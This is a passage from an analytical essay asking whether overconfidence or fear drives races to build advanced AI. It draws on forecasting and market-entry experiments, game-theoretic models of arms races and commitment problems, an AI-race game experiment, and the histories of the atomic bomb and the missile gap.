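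Two minutes of training made officials' estimates more accurate. Before the survey, Friedman gave a random group of 689 officials a text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident and would have scored better with more cautious estimates. This group scored better, averaging 0.274 against 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the text, and about nine-tenths of the improvement came from greater caution. The effect is impressive for two minutes' reading, but the trained officials still did worse on average than someone who answered "50%" throughout. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment can't show whether the caution lasted.

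The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they saw. For 280 questions, Friedman asked some of them about one possibility and others about its opposite, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS or the other way round. The average answers to each pair should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110%. Friedman suggests that the same habit may contribute to mutual optimism, because people find it easier to imagine how something could happen than how it could fail to. If so, leaders on both sides who ask "will we win?" will lean towards yes. But 110% is well below the 140% that ruled out a bargain in Fearon's example, so an average bias of this size would only lead rivals to refuse a bargain if they were already close to doing so.

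Excess certainty also makes pessimists too pessimistic. Statements to which Friedman's officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. A laggard with the same habit might put its chance of winning at 10% when the evidence supports 32%. In the earlier example in which an actor lost half a point by racing, an actor with a 32% chance needed about 74% trust in its rival before it would hold back. At 10%, it would hold back even if it didn't trust its rival at all. Too much certainty can therefore take a laggard out of a race, which overplacement would not do.

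Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested for overplacement with real money. Groups of 12 to 16 players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only a few successful entrants. Those entrants shared $50, and the higher ranked received more. The other entrants lost $10 each, and players who stayed out neither gained nor lost. Five entrants too many would reduce the group's combined profit to zero. The experimenters ranked players at random in some rounds and by their skill at puzzles or trivia in others.

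More players entered when skill decided the ranking, and the entrants earned less as a result. Camerer and Lovallo asked the players to predict how many would enter, and many of those who joined skill contests expected so many entrants that the average one would lose money. They thought they would do better than average. The problem was worse when the recruiters had announced in advance that skill would matter. The announcement attracted people who thought they were good at trivia, and they forgot that their opponents had volunteered for the same reason.

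*Overconfidence in Wargames* (Johnson et al., 2006) looked at conflict more directly. About 200 people played the leaders of fictional countries quarrelling over diamonds. Before starting, they predicted their rank among all the players, and they tended to rank themselves too high. The more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. This is the only one of the three studies to link people's confidence in their own chances to aggression against a rival. However, the experimenters did not vary anyone's confidence, so the link might exist because aggressive people are also confident.

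Others doubt that overplacement explains these results. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people enter skill contests because they like uncertain gambles in areas where they feel competent, and that overconfidence itself plays no role. They report an experiment that supports this. Task difficulty also matters. In market-entry games by Moore and Cain (2007) and others, players crowded into contests over easy tasks and neglected contests over difficult ones, apparently because they noticed that a task was hard for them but forgot that it would be hard for everyone else too.

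### From quizzes and wargames to AI

None of these studies asked the leaders of AI companies, or officials in charge of AI policy, for their odds of winning. If such leaders misjudge those odds as badly as Friedman's officials misjudged his statements, one who felt 91% sure of winning might have only a 58% chance. That leader would be just confident enough to refuse the enforced half share in the earlier example, giving up 3 points for a gamble worth about 1.9. But Friedman distinguishes excess certainty from people's overestimates of their own abilities, so his results don't directly measure whether leaders overestimate their chances of winning.

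The studies of overplacement are more relevant, but they suggest opposite conclusions. Like Camerer and Lovallo's volunteers, the founders of AI companies chose to enter a contest of skill against others who had made the same choice. Founders will overrate their chances if they compare themselves with typical engineers rather than with other founders. But building superintelligence is extremely hard, and people tend to underrate themselves relative to others on hard tasks. No one knows which effect is stronger in an AI laboratory.

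Friedman's survey also recorded quick intuitions, while companies and governments can spend months on a decision. Careful analysis sometimes removes overconfidence or even reverses it. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes that found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit. Yet he doubts that deliberation always helps, because first impressions tend to anchor later judgments, and groups of like-minded people can become more extreme as they talk. He gives the example of the Bush administration, which did little systematic analysis of the long-term risks before it invaded Iraq.

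Friedman attributes part of the officials' overconfidence to a lack of feedback, since hardly anyone tells them how often they are right. AI developers get some feedback, because they can compare their models with their rivals' whenever a new one comes out. That should keep their opinions of today's products fairly realistic, but it helps much less with estimating who will finish first, because the race ends only once and nobody can practise predicting the result.

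Even a survey of AI leaders could suggest overconfidence where there is none. Suppose there are ten laboratories, five strong and five weak, and none knows which kind it is. Each runs a trial that strong laboratories always pass and that two of the five weak ones fail. Eight laboratories pass, of which five are strong, so each of the eight can reasonably put its chance of being in the top half at 62.5%. Eight of the ten laboratories then believe, through correct reasoning, that they are probably better than average. Their estimates also match the actual number of strong laboratories, since eight times 62.5% is five.

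A better test would ask all the contestants at the same moment to estimate their own odds of winning, then add up the estimates. If the total came to 180%, the contestants would be mutually optimistic. To show that they were also overconfident, a researcher would need to know what evidence each one had, or give them all the same evidence and find that the total stayed high.

### Whether overconfidence makes rivals race harder

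So far the argument has treated racing as a yes-or-no choice. A developer also decides how hard to race, and more confidence does not always mean more effort. Economists often study this with a model that goes back to Gordon Tullock, in which contestants spend resources to improve their chance of a prize. Suppose that the prize is worth 100 and that a rival spends 25. If an actor spends x and believes that each unit of its own spending is worth a units of its rival's, it puts its chance of winning at

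ax / (ax + 25).

It then chooses the x that maximizes its expected prize minus its spending. The table shows the result for different beliefs about a, with the rival's spending held at 25.

| What the actor thinks its spending is worth, compared with the rival's | What it spends | Its estimate of its chance |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 0 | 0% |
| Half as much | 20.7 | 29% |
| The same | 25 | 50% |
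| Twice as much | 22.9 | 65% |
| Four times as much | 18.75 | 75% |

Effort peaks when the actor thinks the contest is even. Suppose its spending is actually a quarter as effective as its rival's. If it knew this, it would give up. If it wrongly thinks the two are equal, it spends 25. But if the two are equal and the actor believes it is four times as effective, it cuts its spending by a quarter because it expects to win comfortably anyway. Overconfidence therefore keeps a weak laggard in the race but may cause a leader to spend less. The leader might put the savings into safety work, or it might lose its lead.

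A laggard's persistence is easier to see in a model that follows contestants over time. Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)*, model a large population of entrepreneurs who search for valuable discoveries. Searching costs money, and an entrepreneur can stop at any time and keep the best thing she has found. No project actually gets better or worse on average, but every entrepreneur believes that her own will tend to improve. She knows that the others believe the same about theirs, but she thinks they are wrong, so their confidence doesn't reduce hers. Fey and Ramsay's argument can fail when rivals hold differing convictions of this kind.

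An entrepreneur in this model quits when her current project has fallen too far below her best result so far. Overconfidence makes her tolerate a larger drop. Without any concern for status, an entrepreneur who expects her project to improve at a rate worth 80% of her search costs tolerates about twice the drop that a realistic one would. Average search time grows with the square of that drop, so she searches for about four times as long. An overconfident population therefore makes better discoveries, and those who were already doing best gain the most, so both output and inequality rise.

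In this model, overconfidence never makes anyone relax. The entrepreneurs care about their rank, but the reward for moving up shrinks near the top, where they keep searching mainly because a better discovery is worth more in itself. An AI developer might keep going for the same reason, though a developer that doesn't care who is ahead isn't really racing. Complacency is more likely in contests with a single large prize, because improving on a winning position earns little.

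Howes and colleagues also compared 50 countries and found that the share of people who said they could start a business was the best predictor of how many did, while willingness to take risks barely predicted it. This suggests that entrepreneurs are confident in their abilities rather than fond of risk. It doesn't show that they are overconfident, because people who can start a business are also likely to say so.

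Overconfidence may even improve a competitor's chances of winning. Johnson and Fowler's *The evolution of overconfidence* describes the view that it raises the chance of success by strengthening ambition, morale and persistence, or by making a bluff more convincing. The paper adds that it also leads to faulty assessments and hazardous decisions. An AI company with a 40% chance of winning might believe it had 60%, recruit better researchers because of that belief, and end up with a 50% chance. It would still be overconfident, but by 10 percentage points instead of 20. Rivals could not all benefit this way, because their chances can't add up to more than 100%.

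One actor's overconfidence can also make another afraid of falling behind. In the spending example, if a weak laggard judges its prospects correctly and gives up, the leader can win with hardly any effort. But if the laggard thinks it is as good as the leader, it stays in, and the leader has to keep spending to avoid being overtaken. The leader may race because its rival is overconfident, even if it judges its own chances correctly.

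## Why would an actor race while doubting that it will win?

An actor that doubts it will win may still race if it expects to be worse off by holding back. In the worked example, an actor with a 20% chance of winning raced unless it trusted its rival enough. The example did not explain where distrust comes from, but theories of arms races offer several explanations, none of which requires overconfidence.

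### When one side's safety is the other's danger

In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Suppose a government builds a data centre to train an AI system that finds flaws in its own software before foreign hackers do. The same system can find flaws in other countries' software. A rival can see the data centre but not its purpose, so it assumes it is meant for attacks and builds a bigger one. The first government knows it meant no harm, so it concludes that the rival had no reason to feel threatened and must be planning something hostile, and it expands again.

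Each government is only trying not to be the weaker one, so neither has to expect victory. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits Jervis with using this logic to explain how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war.

In this spiral, governments misread each other's motives, which they could do even if both estimated their chances of winning perfectly. Jervis thought leaders fall into the spiral partly because they don't understand it. He also argued that the dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defending is easier than attacking. General-purpose AI is hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because the same model can patch a power grid's software or break into it.

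As *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) points out, this account doesn't explain why rational leaders would race if both governments knew that both preferred mutual restraint. Fearon similarly argues that the lack of a world government to stop states from fighting isn't enough to explain war, because states could still strike a bargain that spares them the losses of fighting. Something must therefore prevent them from reaching that bargain.

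### Promises that a stronger rival need not keep

One obstacle is what Fearon calls a commitment problem. A rival that will be stronger tomorrow can't bind itself today.

Suppose two states can divide $100 or fight over it at a cost of $20 each, as in Fearon's example of mutual optimism. The first state has a 45% chance of winning a war today, but its rival is about to acquire a weapon that will make the rival unbeatable. Fighting now is worth $25 to the first state (45% of $100, minus the $20 cost). If it waits, the rival could win for certain next year and keep $80 after paying for the war, so the rival has no reason to leave the first state more than $20. The first state therefore fights now, although it will probably lose.

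Fighting today is worth $35 to the rival, so both states would prefer a peaceful split over fighting, with $40 for the first state and $60 for the rival. The rival may offer this sincerely. But the first state can foresee that once the rival has the weapon, it can get $60 by keeping its word or at least $80 by breaking it.

In an AI race, AGI is the new weapon, and racing can take the place of fighting. A country that is behind may believe that the leader intends to share, but that nobody will be able to hold the leader to its promise once it has a decisive advantage. If so, a 20% chance of building AGI first may look better than depending on the leader's generosity. Proof that the leader is behaving well today would not remove this fear, because the fear is about what the leader will be able to do later.

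A state has more to fear from the future when power shifts quickly. Suppose the first state's odds of winning were going to fall from 45% to 30% instead of to zero. The rival would then expect only $50 from a war next year, so it could credibly promise the first state as much as $50, twice what the first state expects from fighting now. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that bring future bargaining power. A developer that expects AI to advance gradually therefore has less reason to fear falling behind than one that expects a sudden jump.

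Commitment problems don't always lead to racing. A state that can't catch up might prefer sabotage or a pre-emptive attack, the danger that *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* emphasises.

### How a few committed racers can start a race

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, the two sides fail to hold back merely because each is unsure how much the other dislikes racing. Neither side is about to become stronger.

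Two countries decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. A country that holds back while its rival builds loses *d*. A country that builds pays a cost *c*, which only it knows, and gains a small bonus *μ* if its rival held back. If it thinks its rival will build with probability *p*, it does better to build when

c < (1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose that *d* is 12, *μ* is 0.5, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Only the 5% of countries with costs below 0.5 will build regardless of what their rivals do. The other 95% would most prefer that neither side build.

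But every country knows that its rival has a 5% chance of being committed. Against that risk, a country does better to build if its cost is below about 1.08, so 11% of countries build, rather than 5%. Every country can work this out too, and against an 11% risk, countries with costs up to about 1.74 should build, which raises the share that builds to 17%. If they keep reasoning this way, the share rises to 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and finally 100%. In nine pairs out of ten, neither country is committed, yet both build. The same happens if only 1% are committed, although it takes more steps.

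Few leaders would reason through nine steps in advance. The spread could also happen as each government reacts to the weapons it sees others building.

The chain can break. Suppose that 5% of countries are committed, as before, but every other country has a cost of at least 5. A 5% risk persuades only countries with costs below 1.08 to build, so no uncommitted country meets that threshold and the chain stops at the first step. Baliga and Sjöström show more generally that a tiny chance of meeting a committed builder makes an arms race certain only if enough countries are nearly as willing to build as the committed ones. Even when the chain breaks, a race remains possible, because every country prefers to build if it is sure that its rival will.

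Making one side's costs public also helps. In the numerical example, if everyone could see that one country's cost was above 1.08, that country could hold back, and so could any rival that wasn't committed. This suggests that even one-sided openness about a government's motives could prevent a race.

Talking can also help, even though countries are free to lie. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each country calls itself a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to build. Countries with high costs say they are doves. So do the toughest countries, which hope to build while their rivals hold back. Countries in between care most about matching their rival's choice, so they say they are hawks. Two hawks both hold back, because each now knows the other isn't tough enough to build regardless. A hawk and a dove both build. Two doves usually hold back, but occasionally one has lied and builds. If the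 toughest countries are rare enough, talking brings the chance of an arms race close to zero.

Talk would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing no matter what the other says. In the model, a country that builds always keeps up with its rival, but a developer in a winner-take-all AI race can build and still lose. A developer with almost no chance of winning gains little by joining, so fear should spread most easily among closely matched rivals.

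A rival's aggression can also make an actor back down. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds that one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict would do little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other side more inclined to back down. Many people expect a large advantage from being first to AGI, but a catastrophe would do serious harm. Whether that prospect makes an actor back down depends on whether backing down would protect it from that harm.

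### When even the winner loses

A firm that leaves the race can't escape a catastrophe that kills everybody. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses this assumption in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. As more firms enter, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

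Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that a success is worth 100 to the firm that achieves AGI first, a catastrophe costs every firm 50, and haste has pushed the risk of catastrophe to 70%. Being first is then worth

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5.

Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0. But if a rival builds it, a firm that stayed out gets no prize and still faces the 70% risk, which is worth −35. If the firm joins as one of ten equal competitors, it has a 10% chance of winning, worth −5, and a 90% chance of losing, worth −35, for an average of −32. So it joins if its research costs less than 3, knowing that it will probably lose and that even winning would on average leave it worse off than if nobody had built AGI.

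These numbers leave out any effect the firm's own entry has on the risk. If its entry raised the risk from 70% to more than 75%, the firm would do better to stay out. Ignoring this effect is more reasonable for a small firm that copies others than for a leading laboratory.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". That sounds more like resignation than fear of being dominated by a victorious rival. The firm races because holding back would not protect it.

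The model may explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while investing billions in AI. It also explains why they might sincerely ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure to cut corners. However, a company that thought its safety work was much better than its rivals' might behave the same way, so this behaviour is weak evidence for the model. Tan's *The Suicide Region* addresses a similar puzzle about governments. Standard investment theory predicts that investors will wait when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan explains this as a contest in which each tries to move first.

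### When a laggard takes the risk

Being behind can make an actor give up or make it reckless. In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) try to work out which will happen when two states compete over a dangerous technology.

In the model, both states learn more about the technology over time, and in each period a state can wait or deploy what it has. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the two. Winning brings no reward except escaping defeat, so fear of losing is the only reason to hurry.

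In a simplified version of the laggard's decision, it is certain to lose if it waits, so waiting is worth −*e*. If it deploys its crude system now, it has a 19% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance of failing harmlessly and then losing anyway. Deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.7*e*, which is better than waiting if *e* is above about 0.37. So a state with only a 19% chance of winning would still gamble if it considered defeat more than about 37% as bad as disaster. If its chance of winning were only 4%, with the same risk of disaster, it would gamble only if it considered defeat more than about 73% as bad.

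In the full model, a laggard that waits might still catch up, so it will cut corners only if it strongly dislikes losing and its system has some chance of working. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating and those far behind give up, but the ones in between are tempted to take a short cut. The researchers also note that Britain would probably not cut corners to catch up with an American weapons project, whereas Russia might.

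A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the laggard is reasonably capable, the risk of disaster falls when the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a system it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is hopeless, catching up makes the race more dangerous. A leader facing a desperate laggard may also deploy early, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

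Safer technology can make matters worse in this model. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful systems at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. At slightly higher risks, the laggard can be content to wait, so a safety improvement that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could tempt it to deploy.

Neither state is ever overconfident here, because each can see exactly how much the other knows, whereas real laggards have to guess. Suppose *e* is 0.5 in the simplified example. A laggard with a 4% chance of winning should wait, but it would deploy if it wrongly believed its chance was 19%. It would be racing because it feared defeat, but it would not have raced without overestimating its chances.

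### An experiment with safe and unsafe development

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026) tests how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them, and told each player to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 people.

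Every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied received 50 units each.

Unsafe also paid better in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But at the end, players who won or tied, unlike those who lost, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Always choosing Unsafe carried the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and choosing it half the time carried half that risk.

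Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. Both predictions failed. Players in the 60% and 90% groups each chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing how the first players behaved, chose it 64% of the time.

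In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe in an even race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 83% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

A lead seemed to make players more careful. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). But this result is fragile, because the coefficient shrank to −0.238 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the calculation. The effect also depended on what happened in the previous round, as the table shows.

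| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Player chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | 19% higher |
| Both chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

So among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, so the bottom two rows probably describe most of the game. A simpler calculation, in which a lead had the same effect in every situation, also showed slightly more Unsafe play among players who were ahead, but the effect was not significant. The paper's title therefore expresses much more certainty than its results support.

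Still, the reversal doesn't rule out fear. Under these rules, players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponents. Naturally reckless players would therefore end up in front and stay reckless, which could hide a real tendency to relax once ahead. Winning also required choosing Unsafe more often, so the finding that winners did this more than losers is weak evidence about their motives.

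A more serious problem is that laggards had a reason to choose Unsafe that had nothing to do with fear. A player who was sure to lose faced no risk of a setback and earned 1.4 units more per round by choosing Unsafe. Someone who had calmly given up might therefore play the same way as someone desperate to catch up. The paper infers fear from players' positions and reports no measure of what they believed. A survey after the game asked players whether they had expected their competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, but the paper does not report their answers.

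The response to an opponent's Unsafe choice is the better-supported finding. It is consistent with people racing because they expect a rival to pull ahead, but also with retaliation or imitation. Fernández Domingos and Han note that people often copy each other's moves in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They also caution that their analysis does not establish what caused players' choices.

### Attacking only out of fear

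A better test of fear would remove every other reason to attack. Suppose two players each have some money and can press a button to attack the other. Pressing it costs the attacker a little, costs the victim much more, and prevents the victim from striking back. If neither presses it, both keep all their money, so attacking is worthwhile only as protection.

An experimenter could compare games in which both players can attack with games in which only one can. If people attacked more when their opponent could also attack, that would suggest that fear alone can make people strike first. Spite might explain some attacks on a helpless opponent, but it would not explain the increase.

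Such a game couldn't show how much fear contributes to an AI race, where the winner also gets a prize. But researchers could make the same comparison in a race experiment by pairing some players with rivals who can only choose Safe, and others with rivals who can choose Unsafe. They could then see how much less players race when their rival can't choose Unsafe.

### What people do in simulated AI races

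In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams usually play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. They choose policies and research projects, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. At least 39 of them included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

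In quite a few games, the second-place side attacked the front-runner to stop it from completing the most advanced kind of AI. This looks like fear, since the attackers expected to lose the technological race and thought the winner's AI might threaten their country's existence. It also supports the point that a frightened actor may attack instead of racing harder.

Other behaviour is harder to interpret. Companies urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves. When a team was about to deploy its most advanced AI, facilitators almost always let it choose to delay because of safety concerns, but no team ever did. The teams may have feared that a rival would overtake them, but they may also have wanted to win or expected to be lucky with the dice. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator asked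 each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated.

These observations are a useful source of ideas but can't show how common fear is. The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' actions and then wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Players who lost faced at most an awkward discussion afterwards, so some may have taken risks that a real leader would refuse.

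The facilitators came away more worried that a country losing the race might start a war. They concluded that rivals need an agreement that lets each keep its own government and values, whoever builds the most advanced AI first. They then ran into Fearon's problem, because China could promise to let Western countries develop their own systems after it had won, but could later change its mind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the parties would have to build safeguards into the AI itself and let each other check that these were in place. Rivals would then have to cooperate more closely than they ever have on their most sensitive national security technology.

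## What drove earlier arms races?

Arms races between governments have much higher stakes than simulated races, and in three cases we know fairly well whether leaders believed they were ahead or behind. The races for the atomic bomb and long-range missiles began with fear of a rival that was not in fact ahead. The third race ended in the First World War, and historians still disagree about whether hope or fear did more to cause the war.

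### The German bomb

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and he kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to support work on chain reactions. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and Szilard feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP.

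Many of the scientists who joined the Allied bomb project thought, wrongly, that Germany was ahead, so overconfidence about winning can hardly explain why they started. As Haydn Belfield (2022) recounts in *Are you really in a race?*, the Nazi government considered a crash programme and decided against it in June 1942. Its advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the German project, also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The Allies had no serious competitor by the time Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

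The Americans took a long time to find out that Germany would not get an atomic bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists learned this in the summer of 1943 but made little effort to tell the Americans, who didn't accept what they heard. In November 1944, an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved.

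Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, doubted that Germany could build a bomb first, because the Americans were taking so long even with enormous resources. He stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut, he explains in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about his life. When he heard in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project long before, he resigned. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave for moral reasons. In *The "Doubts" of General Groves*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) cautions that the story is more complicated than it is usually told, and notes that it became public only when Rotblat wrote about it in 1985.

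The work went on without him, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. Fear of a German bomb had started the project but was evidently not needed to sustain it. By 1945 the United States had spent about $2 billion on the project and was still fighting Japan. Belfield thinks stopping a crash programme is probably harder than not starting one.

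However, a different fear may have taken over. According to Byers's *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (2002), many project scientists became less afraid of a German bomb in 1943, as the Allies began to win the war, and more afraid of what would come after the war. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing four decades later and did not vouch for the exact words. If he had the meaning right, Groves no longer saw Germany as the main reason for the bomb months before the Strasbourg papers were found, and "subdue" suggests ambition at least as much as fear.

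Checking whether a racer stops when its rival does can't show that American leaders had stopped being afraid, because they still had to defeat Japan and consider the Soviet Union. The test is a little more informative about individuals. Many of the scientists had joined because of Germany and stayed after that reason was gone. One of them, Szilard, organised a petition in July 1945, which 70 scientists signed, asking the United States not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender.

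Belfield still accepts that the scientists' original decision to race was arguably right, given what they knew. It was worth a great deal of effort to avoid even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October it launched the satellite Sputnik. American ICBM tests failed that year, and in November the Gaither Report, a secret study for the government, warned of a "missile gap". The United States relied mainly on bombers for retaliation, and a few hundred Soviet missiles might have destroyed most of them on the ground.

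The table shows how American estimates changed. The first two come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and the others from the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), a declassified text that the intelligence agencies prepared together.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
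| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at the time |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |

The CIA later decided that even an estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet ICBMs was somewhat high. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, puts the number at exactly four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

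The analysts had gone wrong by inferring what the Soviets would build from what they could build. They could track test flights, so they knew the missile worked, but they could not see the factories or most of the places where launchers might be. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, drafted a note in February 1961 admitting that his staff would rather give no numbers, but did so because the threat was serious and defence planners needed something to plan with. The analysts also decided that a lack of evidence for missile bases did not mean there were none. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The CIA concluded that the Soviets had in fact decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while they developed a better one.

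British analysts made more accurate estimates from much the same raw intelligence, so a shortage of facts only partly explains the problem. Institutional interests may also have contributed. The Air Force, which would get most of the new American missiles, often dissented in favour of higher Soviet numbers, while the Army often argued for lower ones.

Aerial and satellite photographs eventually corrected the error, as the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains. By September 1961, analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many suspected sites turned out to be empty. The new evidence also confirmed that the Soviets had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within reach of Europe. So the Soviet Union was a formidable nuclear power, but it did not have the large ICBM force that Americans had feared most.

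John F. Kennedy's campaign used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. The National Park Service writes that photographs from U-2 spy planes had already disproved the gap, and that Kennedy's opponent, Richard Nixon, kept quiet to protect the secret. The CIA's history, however, dates the discovery to 1961. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, told WGBH in *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he needed only three or four weeks in office to find that the gap was real but in America's favour. His memory may have simplified events, since the official forecast at that point was still for well over 100 Soviet launchers by the summer.

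Ellsberg's fear had been sincere. In his memoir, which Belfield quotes, he describes working seventy-hour weeks at RAND and not joining its generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect. The new estimate shook him because the United States was far ahead and the Soviets had apparently not been racing. They could have built many more missiles in the only years when a surprise attack might have disarmed the United States, but they had chosen not to. Ellsberg therefore had reason to be more confident in both America's chances and Soviet restraint.

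### Why the build-up went on

The United States did not slow down after the new estimate, as it should have if it had been racing only because it thought it was behind. In the same month as the estimate, McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to President Kennedy proposed increasing the number of American ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles from 122 to 1,887 by 1967. McNamara knew about the correction and wrote that the Soviet build-up looked "deliberately paced, not a crash program". By the time of his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), the United States had 1,000 launchers for Minuteman, its main new ICBM, and 656 for submarine-based Polaris missiles.

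McNamara told WGBH that photographs show what a rival has today, but a missile ordered today might take five to seven years to arrive, so he planned for what he called the "most probable worst case". Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, thought about 400 Minutemen would be enough, and McNamara supposed that Kaysen was planning for the most likely case. On this account, the correction removed the fear that the United States was already behind, but photographs of existing missile sites could not remove the fear that it would fall behind later.

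This explains some extra missiles, but McNamara's own memorandum to Kennedy makes it hard to believe that it explains them all. He wrote that even if the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast came true, each side would have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964, and the United States would be well ahead in everything else. He was also confident of spotting a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond, so he had less need to build in advance.

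Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, recalled a political reason for the size of the American missile buildup. In an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), he says he first argued for keeping Eisenhower's plans unchanged, because the Russians would probably match whatever the Americans built. Nobody took him seriously, so he proposed 200 missiles and then, with Kaysen, 400. When they pressed McNamara on why he wanted 1,000, he answered that it was the smallest number he could request without serious political trouble. The campaign had persuaded Congress and the public that the country was in danger, and they expected Kennedy to act.

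McNamara's recollections partly support this. He told WGBH that Congress constantly pushed him to buy more and that the Air Force chief wanted 3,000 Minutemen. The correction may therefore have restrained the build-up without stopping it. In September 1961, the armed services planned a total of 3,569 missiles by 1967, nearly twice as many as McNamara recommended.

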